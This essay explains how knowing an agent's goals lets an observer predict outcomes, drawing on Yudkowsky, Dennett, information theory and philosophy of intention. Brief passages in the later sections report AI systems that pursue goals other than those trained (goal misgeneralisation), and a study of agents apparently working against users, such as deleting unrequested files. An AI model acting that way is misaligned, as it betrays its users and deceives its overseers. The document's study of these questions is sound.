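# Predicting what an agent will bring about from knowing its goals

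## Goals, plans and outcomes

Knowing what someone is trying to achieve often lets an observer predict the result without predicting the actions that produce it. Philosophers of mind and action have studied such predictions, as have decision theorists, control engineers and researchers in agent foundations, who look for mathematical descriptions of agents. The predictions sometimes fail because the observer was wrong about the goal, or because the person changes their mind or tries and does not succeed. How useful it is to know the goal depends on how often these things happen and how exact the prediction needs to be.

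### The airport drive

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He does not know the neighbourhood and cannot predict which way the friend will go at each junction, let alone the whole route. Yet before getting into the car, he confidently predicts that they will end up at the airport. His flight leaves soon, and he would find another way there if he doubted this prediction. He would predict the same outcome if the friend's house were on the other side of the city, even though every turn might be different.

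Predicting an outcome from an agent's goal differs from other shortcuts that skip the intermediate steps. Suppose a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute. Anyone can say that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining a hundred turns, but the rule they use (heads on even minutes) also gives the face at minute 37. A passenger who knows the driver's goal can use it to predict where the drive will end, but not what the driver will do at the thirty-seventh junction. He also doesn't need to know where the drive begins, whereas someone computing a planet's path needs its starting position.

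According to Yudkowsky, the passenger does need to know that his friend, the driver, wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough to drive across it. The last of these is a very abstract fact about both the friend and the city. The passenger can believe it without knowing a single street himself, for example because the friend has lived there for ten years.

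An older version of the story appears in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). His Martian is a perfect physicist who can calculate the motion of every particle in the neighbourhood but has never thought of humans as having aims. The Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after many calculations, including how the driver will brake five miles away to avoid hitting another car. The Earthling's success looks like magic to him, because he can't see how anyone could know that the person who got out at the shop would get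 back into the car. Dennett calls the Earthling's forecast a bit risky but a good bet, which seems right, since people sometimes forget the wine.

### The terms

An *intentional agent* is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict by crediting it with goals and beliefs and assuming that it acts on them. This definition follows Dennett. The observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. The friend qualifies because the passenger can predict where he will go by assuming that he wants to reach the airport and knows the roads fairly well. Dennett's later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) includes any system whose behaviour the method predicts, "whatever its innards".

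A *goal* is the set of results an agent is trying to bring about. The friend's goal is to get his passenger to the airport in time for the flight, and many results would satisfy it, such as arriving ten or forty minutes early, or at one door or another. The set leaves out results that the agent foresees but does not seek. The friend knows that the trip will burn petrol, but that is not part of his goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water contains poison. He neither intends nor desires the harm. An observer who knew only his goal would predict that the cistern would fill, but not that people would die.

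An *intention* is a goal the agent has settled on pursuing. The friend may want both to help and to stay in and watch the match, but once he has decided to drive, he intends to drive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, agents commonly adopt a goal after weighing their options and opportunities. Its entry on intention adds that an intention involves commitment and is more than the agent's strongest desire. The difference between wanting and intending matters to a forecaster because people want many things they never try to get.

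A *plan* is the steps an agent intends to take to reach its goal, including its responses to what may happen on the way. The friend's plan is to take the ring road, then the tunnel if there is a queue at the bridge. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which leave some details to be decided later. The friend, for example, need not decide where to park until he sees the car park. *Execution* is carrying out the steps, in this case by steering and braking.

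An *outcome class* is a group of end states that count as the same result for the purpose of a prediction. For example, "the passenger is at the airport" covers every route, every parking space and every level of petrol in the tank. Such a class can be enormous and still be informative. Yudkowsky says he is far too weak a chess player to tell Garry Kasparov's play from that of a lesser grandmaster, so he would guess the same next move for both in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability he gives to the class of final positions in which Kasparov has won. The game can prove him wrong because that class, though vast, also excludes a vast number of positions. Similarly, people can predict that a chess program will win even when nobody can foresee its moves.

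Grouping end states in this way can capture something real, even for observers who can follow every detail. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict each movement of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real fact about the market, even if they predict every movement correctly.

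### What makes an outcome predictable

A forecast that can hardly fail is of little use. "The car will stop somewhere" is almost certain to be true, and anyone could say it without knowing the friend's goal. Dennett makes this complaint about astrologers, whose prophecies can be so vague that almost any event would seem to confirm them. The natural comparison for the passenger's forecast is therefore the *base rate*, which is how often a result comes about, estimated without knowing any agent's goal. An outcome is predictable from a goal to the extent that knowing the goal lets an observer correctly assign a narrow class of outcomes a higher probability than its base rate.

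Suppose 2% of the cars leaving the friend's street in the morning go to the airport. A stranger watching from a window would give the friend's car a 2% chance of going there. The passenger, who knows what the friend intends, gives it, say, 97%. A standard way to compare the two predictions is to take the logarithm of the probability each gave to what actually happened.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why forecasters should be scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Scoring them in proportion to the probability itself would encourage them to exaggerate. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely would score 0.8 on average by claiming 100%, but only 0.68 by reporting 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2; the companion page gives 0.64, which omits the second term). With the logarithm,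 forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. They also get the same total score whether they answer one big question or break it into parts and answer those.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit stands for a doubling of the probability. When the car reaches the airport, the passenger scores log₂(0.97/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, more than the stranger. When it ends up elsewhere, he scores about 5 bits less, because he gave that result 3% and the stranger gave it 98%. If 97 in 100 such drives do reach the airport, he comes out about 5.3 bits ahead per drive on average. The word "rightly" matters in the definition because the gain depends on how accurate his forecast is. If only half of such drives arrived, the same forecast would gain him less than 0.3 bits on average, while a forecast of 50% would gain him 1.8.

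The same arithmetic deals with a puzzle about the definition of an intentional agent. Dennett asks why the lectern in his lecture room should not count as one, since it behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Attributing that desire to the lectern adds no bits, because everyone already knew it would stay put and the base rate was practically 100%.

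Choosing the base rate is difficult. A traffic count is one option. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a sequel to the airport essay, Yudkowsky instead compares what an agent achieves with what would probably have happened without an agent. His measure is the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one achieved, converted into bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, which is worth 2 bits.

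Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, applies the idea to the drive by imagining a friend who turns at random at every junction. With twenty junctions and three choices at each, any particular route would come up about once in 3.5 billion tries. Many routes lead to the airport, so the chance of arriving would be higher, but surely still far below the 2% from the traffic count. The passenger's knowledge looks much more impressive against this baseline, although he knows no more than he did before.

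Demski finds the random driver artificial. The turns look random to the passenger, but he expects the car to arrive because he believes that his friend is capable and wants to get there. To construct the random driver, he must forget his friend's purpose while keeping everything else he knows about the world, and it is not clear that there is a general way to do this. A traffic count avoids this problem, but its result depends on which cars one counts. The people in those cars also have goals, which the count does not take into account.

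How much an agent achieves is separate from how well an observer can predict it. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes, equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4. One agent always gets the 3, while another gets 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The second agent scores higher on Yudkowsky's measure, with an average of 0.79 bits against 0.58, although the first gets more value on average and is far easier to predict.

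### Coarse and fine outcomes

How predictable the drive is depends on how precisely the observer describes its outcome. The observer could forecast that the car will arrive, that it will arrive by noon, or that it will arrive via the ring road. In this example, the flight requires arrival by noon, half of the airport-bound cars in the count arrive by then, and a third of airport traffic takes the ring road. The passenger doesn't know which roads his friend prefers. The last column shows how many bits short of certainty the passenger's forecast is.

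| Outcome class | Base rate | Probability, knowing the goal | Gain if it happens | Short of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 2% | 97% | 5.6 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Arrives by noon | 1% | 90% | 6.5 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Arrives by the ring road | 0.7% | 32% | 5.6 bits | 1.6 bits |

Adding a condition to "arrives" can never make the outcome more likely, so both of the finer forecasts are harder, though for different reasons. Noon is part of the friend's goal, and the passenger's advantage over the stranger grows when the forecast includes it. The ring road is not part of that goal. Because the measure is logarithmic, a forecaster can split the third row into two questions, whether the car arrives and, if so, by which road. Knowing the goal provides 5.6 bits on the first question and none on the second.

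A goal specifies an outcome only to a certain level of detail, and knowing the goal perfectly does not help predict anything finer. Dennett imagines a customer who orders some baked beans and hears the waiter ask how many. The customer wants beans, but not any particular number of them, so someone who could read his mind would predict beans on the plate but not how many.

The steps are still partly predictable. A chess position typically allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and the friend will not take the coast road if the airport is inland. Dennett concedes that nobody can use this method to predict a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words. But an observer can be very confident about less specific things, such as whether the trader will avoid utility stocks today or whether the politician will break with his party to back the unions.

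Two questions follow. The first is what knowing the goal adds to what an observer could learn by counting past cases. Part of the answer is that it can help predict outcomes in circumstances the past cases do not cover. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two noughts-and-crosses players, one that works out the best move and one that looks its moves up in a fixed table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. Similarly, the passenger still expects to reach the airport when a flood shuts the ring road, although last month's traffic count is then of little use.

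The second question is what uncertainty remains once the observer knows the goal. In the drive, this includes everything the goal leaves open, such as the road, and the 3% chance of not arriving because the friend plans badly, gets lost or has a puncture. All the figures in the third column assume that the first item on the passenger's list is true. He could be wrong about that too, because his friend might prefer that he miss the flight and stay another week.

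## Uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about success

If the passenger doubts that his friend wants him to catch the flight, he can list the goals his friend might have, estimate the chance of reaching the airport under each one, and weight those estimates by how likely he thinks the goals are. For an outcome class O and possible goals g,

P(O) = Σ P(g) × P(O | g)

Here P(g) is the probability that the agent has goal g, P(O | g) is the probability of outcome O if it does, and the sum covers every possible goal. Suppose the passenger thinks there is a 5% chance that his friend would rather keep him for another week, and that in that case they would have a 10% chance of reaching the airport. His forecast falls to 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 93%.

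In the formula, P(g) represents uncertainty about the goal, and P(O | g) represents uncertainty about success. The formula is an ordinary rule of probability, so it doesn't depend on a theory of agency. The goals on the list must exclude one another and cover every case, including that of someone driving just for pleasure.

### Measuring both in bits

The formula gives the probability of an outcome, but doesn't show how much of the observer's uncertainty comes from not knowing the goal. For that he needs a measure of uncertainty. On the logarithmic score, a forecast that gave probability p to what happened falls log₂(1/p) bits short of certainty. *Entropy* is the shortfall he should expect on average, judging by his own probabilities:

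H(O) = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The sum runs over the outcome classes. Entropy is zero when the predictor is certain of the result, and for a given number of classes it is highest when all the classes are equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely classes have an entropy of 2 bits.

To find out how much uncertainty would remain if he knew the goal, the observer calculates the entropy of the outcome separately for each goal and averages the results, weighting them by the probabilities of the goals. This average is the *conditional entropy*, H(O|G). The difference between H(O) and H(O|G) is the *mutual information*, I(O;G), which is what learning the goal is worth on average. So

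H(O) = I(O;G) + H(O|G)

Mutual information is never negative, but learning a particular goal can still leave an observer less certain of the outcome. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a driver is heading to the airport, which he always reaches, and a 10% chance that he is heading to a farm, which he finds only half the time. The outcome has an entropy of 0.57 bits, which rises to 1 bit if the observer learns that the driver is heading to the farm.

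The same quantity also equals H(G) − H(G|O), so an observer learns as much about the outcome from the goal as he would about the goal from the outcome. In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) use both forms to train robots that set their own practice goals. They want a robot that can reach many different states, so that H(S) is high, where S is the state it ends up in. They also want a user who gives it a goal to be fairly sure where it will end up, so that H(S|G) is low. Maximising the mutual information, H(S) − H(S|G), serves both aims. The mutual information would be zero for a robot that ignored its goals, whether it moved at random and reached many states or never moved and was perfectly predictable.

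*Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) describes a cooperative game between two players. One receives a goal and tries to reach it. The other uses the final state to estimate the probability that each candidate goal was the one assigned. They do well only if the first player's results depend on its goals.

### The airport or the station

Consider a driver who is equally likely to be going to the airport or the station. If he fails to reach his destination, he ends up "elsewhere", an outcome class that covers every other place. Suppose he succeeds 90% of the time. An observer who doesn't know his goal gives the airport 45%, the station 45% and elsewhere 10%, so

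H(O) = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(1/0.45) + 0.10 × log₂(1/0.10) = 1.37 bits.

Once the observer knows the goal, he assigns a 90% probability to the agent reaching that destination and 10% to it ending up elsewhere. The entropy is now 0.47 bits, which is 0.90 bits lower than before he learned the goal.

If the driver succeeds only half the time, the probabilities become 25%, 25% and 50%, and H(O) is 1.5 bits. An observer who knows the goal still faces an even chance of success or failure, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so learning the goal removes only 0.5 bits. The observer starts out about equally unsure of the outcome for both drivers, but learning the goal removes two-thirds of that uncertainty for the able driver and one-third for the weak one.

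These figures follow a general rule. Let s be the probability of success, the same for every goal, and suppose that all failures land in one class that is nobody's goal. Imagine that the observer sees the outcome and tries to work out the goal. With probability s the agent has succeeded, and the outcome gives the goal away. With probability 1 − s it has failed, and because failures look the same whatever the goal was, he is as unsure of the goal as he was at the start. On average he is therefore left with (1 − s) × H(G), which gives

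I(O;G) = H(G) − (1 − s) × H(G) = s × H(G)

Learning the driver's goal reduces uncertainty about the outcome by the goal's entropy times the probability of success. The same formula gives the mutual information for an erasure channel, which delivers each symbol either correctly or as a blank. Here the symbol represents the driver's goal, and a blank represents a failed drive. *Noisy channel coding* (Lu, 2024) derives the formula for a one-bit message. *Exercise 3.11*, from the online communications engineering course LNTwww, extends the channel to any number of symbols and notes that the mutual information is greatest when all of them are equally likely. With four equally likely destinations and a 90% chance of success, learning the goal would reduce uncertainty about the outcome by 1.8 bits.

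The remaining uncertainty, H(O|G), depends on how close s is to a half. An observer who knows a driver's goal is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty whether the driver succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. But when the driver succeeds 10% of the time, knowing his goal removes only 0.10 bits, because the observer could have predicted "elsewhere" without it.

The rule needs adjusting if some goals are harder to reach than others. Suppose the driver reaches the airport 90% of the time but the station only 50%. His average success rate is 70%, but learning his goal gives 0.80 bits of information about the outcome rather than 0.70. The extra information comes from the failures, because five-sixths of them are now failed trips to the station.

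The change is larger when the way a drive fails depends on its goal. For example, failed airport drives might end on the ring road and failed station drives in the town centre. Or confusing signs at one junction might send drivers who misread them to the other destination. The table compares these cases with the original one, in bits.

| Where failed drives end | H(O) at 90% success | Worth of the goal | H(O) at 50% success | Worth of the goal |
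|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same place, whatever the goal | 1.37 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| A different place for each goal | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| The other destination | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0 |

When each goal has its own way of failing, knowing the goal gives a full bit of information about the result, however often the driver fails. When failure takes him to the other destination and he succeeds half the time, knowing the goal gives no information, because he is equally likely to arrive at either place whichever he wanted. Lu gives the corresponding formula for a line that sometimes flips a bit. By that formula, a driver who goes to the wrong destination nine times out of ten is as predictable from his goal as one who goes to the right one nine times out of ten, because mutual information measures how much the result depends on the goal, not how often the agent achieves it.

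For a given success rate, the uncertainty that remains once the goal is known, H(O|G), is the same in all three rows, because each goal has only one way of failing. If the 50% driver's failures were spread evenly over eight places, H(O|G) would rise from 1 bit to 2.5. An observer who only wants to know whether the driver arrives can count the eight places as one outcome, which brings the uncertainty back to 1 bit.

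### Four cases

An observer may or may not know an agent's goal, and may think the agent able or weak. Prediction is hardest when the observer knows neither the goal nor the agent's ability. The figures below use the original example, in which a driver who fails always ends up elsewhere. An able driver succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 50%. In the last row, the observer thinks the driver is equally likely to be able or weak.

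| Case | Airport | Station | Elsewhere | H(O) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal (airport), able agent | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Known goal (airport), weak agent | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Unknown goal, able agent | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.37 |
| Both unknown | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.58 |

When we know an agent's goal and the agent is able to achieve it, most of the remaining risk comes from events along the way. For example, if a friend who has lived in a city for ten years is driving you somewhere in it, asking him again where he is going would not reduce that risk.

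In the case of a known goal and a weak agent, the friend wants to help but arrived in the city yesterday. The passenger trusts his intentions completely but still does no better than a coin toss at predicting whether they will arrive. If the driver were even weaker, the passenger could predict failure with more confidence. Similarly, it is fairly safe to predict that a beginner who wants to beat a grandmaster will lose, although knowing the beginner's goal adds little to that prediction.

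When an agent is able but its goal is unknown, an observer can be fairly sure that it will get what it wants without knowing what that is. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) discusses an example from machine learning called goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Other failures to generalise leave a system acting at random or unable to do anything useful. An observer who sees a system succeed may not be able to tell that it has the wrong goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), success becomes a weaker sign of a system's goals as its abilities grow, since behaving helpfully can also serve other ends. In the driving example, a driver who wants to steal the luggage might also take his passenger most of the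 way to the airport.

An observer may know neither what an agent is trying to do nor whether it will succeed. A passenger whose car is heading away from the airport may be unable to tell whether the driver is lost or has somewhere else in mind. The same difficulty arises in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems apparently working against their users. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of its instructions. The study's scoring rules favour ordinary error when the evidence is unclear. According to the study, the boundary is blurred, and error is likely to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models improve. Learning more about an agent's competence may therefore also change an observer's mind about its goals.

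### How an observer can find out

The simplest way to learn an agent's goal is to ask. This works well if the agent knows its goal and answers honestly, but the answer may give no information about whether it will succeed. An observer can also watch what the agent does. How much he learns from an action depends on whether agents with different goals would have acted differently in the same situation. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) measures this by the mutual information between actions and goals, given the agent's state. If the routes to the airport and the station share their first five miles, a passenger can't tell from the driver's steering over those miles which one the driver wants to reach.

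Researchers have also looked for goals in the internal states of artificial systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither observing behaviour nor probing internal states objectively measures goal-directedness, and that either method shows only how well a formal model fits the system. A forecaster can accept much of this, since he needs a model that predicts well, but he has less reason to trust the model where nobody has checked its predictions.

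We learn how competent an agent is by testing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. This is close to P(O | g), the probability of success O given that the agent has goal g, so the tester has to make sure the agent is trying. If a job applicant drives badly in a driving test because he doesn't want the job, the examiner learns little about his skill.

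Tests of this kind need many trials to support a confident claim. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, uses a common rule of thumb for tasks a model never solves. If the model fails all n attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 3/n, which for 128 attempts is 2.3%. The same rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every attempt succeeds. To claim that his friend fails at most 3% of the time, the passenger would need to see about a hundred drives without a failure, which is more than most friends take together.

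Test conditions also matter. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a program that has a robot attempt a task from chosen starting states. If the robot can move a vehicle only when the vehicle's battery is charged, the program learns that the charge is a precondition. Other agents can also affect the result. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, gives the example of Joe, who never misses a basket when he plays alone but may do worse when Ray is defending, so his solo practice would be weak evidence of how he will do in a match.

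Even when an observer knows exactly how competent an agent is, the result still depends partly on chance. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) distinguishes odds that are already known from odds that an observer doesn't know but could work out from enough data. Testing an agent turns unknown odds into known ones. In the last row of the table above, finding out whether the driver is able or weak removes only 0.15 bits of uncertainty, while learning his goal removes 0.70. An observer who knows both is still left with 0.73 bits on average. But the observer can use the test result again tomorrow, when the driver may want to go somewhere else.

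Alnazer and co-authors also describe situations in which more data helps only up to a point and probabilities express beliefs rather than frequencies. The passenger's 5% chance that his friend wants him to miss this flight seems to be an example, since he cannot repeat the visit a hundred times and count how often his friend wants that.

An observer can also be uncertain about the agent's plan. Werner defines one entropy over the strategies an agent may be following and another over the futures that a given strategy allows. If the passenger has heard on the radio that the bridge is shut and then learns that his friend plans to cross it, he can lower his estimate of their chances without changing his mind about his friend's goal or general skill.

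### Whether goals and competence are independent

An observer could estimate the agent's goal and its competence separately only if learning about one gave no information about the other. The decomposition does not need this independence, because P(O | g) can differ from goal to goal, but the rule s × H(G) assumes that the agent is equally likely to succeed at every goal.

There is some reason to treat uncertainty about an agent's goal separately from uncertainty about whether it will succeed. Many skills serve almost any goal. A friend who knows the city well could find the station as easily as the airport, so his knowledge of the roads doesn't indicate which he wants to reach. A system can also keep its skills while pursuing a different goal, as happens in goal misgeneralisation.

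Agents tend to choose goals they think they can reach. Suppose a driver succeeds on 90% of trips to the airport and 50% of trips to a remote quarry, and chooses the airport nine times out of ten. He succeeds on 86% of his trips overall. If someone else sent him to each destination equally often, he would succeed on 70%. An agent's success rate on goals it chose for itself can therefore overstate how well it would do on goals that others set.

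Pong and colleagues build this dependence into their method. Their robot draws its practice goals from states it has already reached, or from a model fitted to those states, with extra weight on the rare ones. Its abilities therefore affect which goals it tries next, which in turn affects what it learns to do. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the goals eventually spread evenly over all valid states. In one experiment, a real robot learned to open a door in about five hours, with no reward designed for the task. An observer who knew which states the robot had reached could make a fair guess at its next goal.

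More capable agents do not always succeed more often. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that they can form or pursue more complex goals. A good climber who attempts harder mountains may turn back as often as a beginner on a hill, so judging the two by success rate alone would make them seem equally skilled.

In Werner's strict sense, an agent plans a result only if every future its strategy allows contains that result, so planning something implies, by definition, being able to do it. He concedes that a realistic version needs background assumptions about the circumstances, and he also offers a probabilistic version. The strict sense is too strong for the passenger's purposes, since someone new to the city can intend to reach the airport but fail to get there.

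Agents also revise their goals when a plan goes badly. In another of his definitions, Werner represents an intention that holds only while the result remains worthwhile enough, so an unexpected drawback or a tempting alternative can end it. A weaker agent is likely to run into trouble more often, and so may abandon more of its goals. An intention can also lapse before the agent acts on it. An agent can change a step without changing its goal, as when a driver switches from the bridge to the tunnel but still wants to reach the airport.

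Whether a change of goal adds to goal uncertainty or success uncertainty depends on whether G is the agent's initial goal or its final one. Suppose a driver always sets out for the airport, but on 20% of days he decides to go to the station instead because of bad traffic, and he always reaches the place he finally chooses. If G is his initial goal, he succeeds 80% of the time, and an observer who knows G still has 0.72 bits of success uncertainty. If G is his final goal, he always succeeds, and the same 0.72 bits are goal uncertainty. Both definitions give the same forecast of where the car will stop. But an observer who treats the change of mind as a failure, and also allows for it when estimating the driver's goal, counts it twice.

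## What an intention implies about success

On Monday, a man tells a friend that he intends to drive her to the airport on Friday. Philosophers of action have long disagreed about whether this also tells her that he expects to succeed. If intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, a sincere statement of intention comes with a forecast from the person who has the most control over the result. Otherwise, she has to judge for herself how likely he is to do it.

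### Why intending seems to require belief

Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, connected deciding what to do with being certain what one will do. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, give an everyday example. A friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, because she would like to share a hotel room. Daniel answers this question about the future by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding, what it would cost and whether he has an obligation to go, rather than by working out how often he turns up at weddings. Once he has decided to go, he can tell her that he will be there.

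Their explanation is that Daniel's intention is itself a belief about what he will do, reached by thinking about what is worth doing. They compare two students who each say "I am going to fail this exam" and believe it on different grounds. One has noticed how little he has studied and is making a prediction. The other wants to fail, perhaps to impress someone, and is stating an intention.

Paul Grice's *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971) argues from what people find odd to say. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his companion tells him he will enjoy it. The man replies that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. The baffled companion protests that the man should have said he hoped to go, or that he would go if he was not in prison. Grice concludes that, in the strict sense of the word,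 people intend only what they are sure they will do.

This leaves Grice with a problem, because if deciding to do something were enough to justify believing that one will do it, people could believe things because they wanted them to be true. He calls this "licensed wishful thinking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers that people infer what they will do from the state of their own will and premises about their abilities. If that is right, the friend makes his forecast much as the passenger does. He has better evidence of how determined he is, but if he moved to the city yesterday, he may know no more about the traffic than the passenger.

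Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, distinguishes philosophers who identify intentions with beliefs from those, like Grice, who hold only that an intention involves a belief. A forecaster can ignore this difference, because both accounts share the strong view that someone who intends to reach the airport believes he will. A weaker view requires only that he not believe he will fail, and the weakest requires only that he believe success is possible.

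### The carbon copier and the long shot

The best-known counterexample to the strong view comes from "Intending", a 1978 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). A man presses hard on his pen, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the last sheet, yet if ten legible copies come out, he has certainly made them intentionally. Davidson also describes a man who writes a will to provide for his children and dies still unsure whether it will. Both men are already acting, whereas the friend's drive is four days away. But Davidson argues that if someone can doubt that he is now doing what he intends, he can surely doubt that he will do what he intends to do later.

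Davidson also answers the concert story. Someone who says "I will do it" in the right circumstances entitles his hearer to think that he believes it, but Davidson argues that this may come from saying it rather than from intending it. The concertgoer described his intention accurately but misled his companion, and could have corrected this by adding that he might be in jail. So the passenger learns more when his friend tells him "I'll drive you" than when he sees the drive in his friend's diary, because in telling him the friend vouches for the result.

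Long shots are a harder case. *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter, 2022) puts the odds against a hole-in-one at about 3,000 to 1 for a professional golfer and 12,000 to 1 for an amateur. Suppose a professional needs one to win a tournament and aims straight at the hole, knowing that he will almost certainly miss.

| What intending requires | Does the copier intend ten copies? | Does the golfer intend a hole-in-one? | What the intention shows about the agent's expectations |
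|---|---|---|---|
| Believing one will succeed | No | No | He thinks he will succeed |
| Not believing one will fail | Yes | Only if being nearly sure of missing falls short of believing it | He has not written off his chances |
| Believing success possible | Yes | Yes | He gives himself some chance |

Davidson's own position, near the bottom of the table, is that people cannot intend what they believe to be impossible. He allows that being reasonably sure something will get in the way may also rule out an intention, but holds that ordinary uncertainty does not.

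The strong view helps a forecaster less than it appears to. It lets him infer confidence from intention, but he can't be sure that an agent intends something until he knows that the agent is confident. Someone who watches the copier pressing on his pen can see what he is trying to produce, but not how likely he thinks he is to succeed, and changing the definition of "intend" gives the observer no new evidence about either. Even a confident agent can be wrong, like a beginner who fully expects to beat a grandmaster.

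### Intending only to try

The best reply on behalf of the strong view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gilbert Harman and David Velleman, is that people in such cases intend only to try. The copier intends to try to make ten copies and believes he will try, so his intention and his belief match. The golfer likewise intends to try for the hole. Davidson concedes that people sometimes talk this way about future actions when the outcome is doubtful enough.

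But he thinks the description is wrong for the copier, who is already trying and intends to make the copies. Another question, which the encyclopedia traces to David Pears and Hugh McCann, is whether someone who tries and fails has done what he intended. If the copier intended only to try, he has done what he intended even when the tenth sheet is blank, and it is hard to explain why he is disappointed and starts again. The reply works even less well for a forgetful man who intends to post some bills on his way to work, because he doubts he will remember and so may not believe he will even try.

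Marušić and Schwenkler defend the strong view differently, by treating such intentions as partial. A basketball player taking a free throw intends to score provided that he doesn't shoot wrongly, and he believes that he will score on the same condition, so his belief matches his intention, as the strong view requires. Davidson had already objected to adding such conditions. Nobody can list everything that might stop him, so the conditions grow until the agent intends to act "if nothing prevents me", which gives almost no information about what he expects or will do. For forecasting, this objection seems right, because a player who scores one time in ten and a player who scores nine times in ten can both believe that they will score unless they shoot wrongly.

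Other defenders deny that the copier makes his copies intentionally, because he succeeds by luck. Michael Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. Shepherd and Carter answer with examples of skilled people who often fail. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a hit in a little over a third of his official attempts (a batting average of .359, against .263 for the average major-league player). His hits came from years of practice and exceptional control of his swing, and it would be strange to call them all lucky. Professional golfers also miss often, holing about 30% of twelve-foot putts.

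Shepherd and Carter argue against the claim that people must know what they are doing to do it intentionally, and they are willing to suppose that the batter believes he will succeed. But their figures also count against the strong view. A batter who took his own average seriously would not believe that he was about to get a hit, and it would be odd if learning his average stopped him from intending to get one. They hesitate to say that even the greatest golfer makes a hole-in-one intentionally, but that is a judgement about whether he deserves credit for the result, and he could still have intended it.

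In *Success and Knowledge in action*, Kneer describes what he considers a more powerful objection to the knowledge claim than the carbon copier example. The objection is that while someone is still acting, there is no fact about whether he will succeed, so he cannot know that he will. This need not be a problem for a forecaster, who can assign a probability to an undecided outcome.

A more promising version of the strong view allows for degrees of belief. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) quotes a condition from Kieran Setiya, on which someone acting intentionally either believes that he is doing the thing or is more confident of it than he would otherwise be. The condition can also hold for the steps by which he does it. The copier clearly meets it. The golfer probably does too, since he gives the ball a better chance of going in than if he had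 aimed at the middle of the green. This fits how a forecaster uses a goal to raise the probability of a result above its base rate. But the condition sets no minimum probability, so an intention that raised the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000 would satisfy it.

### Failed intentions and false predictions

Davidson's strongest argument against identifying intentions with beliefs is that the reasons for them differ. A sailor sees a squall coming and decides to reef the mainsail, because otherwise the boat may capsize. That risk is a good reason to reef the sail, but it is not in itself a reason to believe that he will. Someone watching from the shore could use it to predict what he will do only by assuming that he has also seen the squall and wants to stay afloat.

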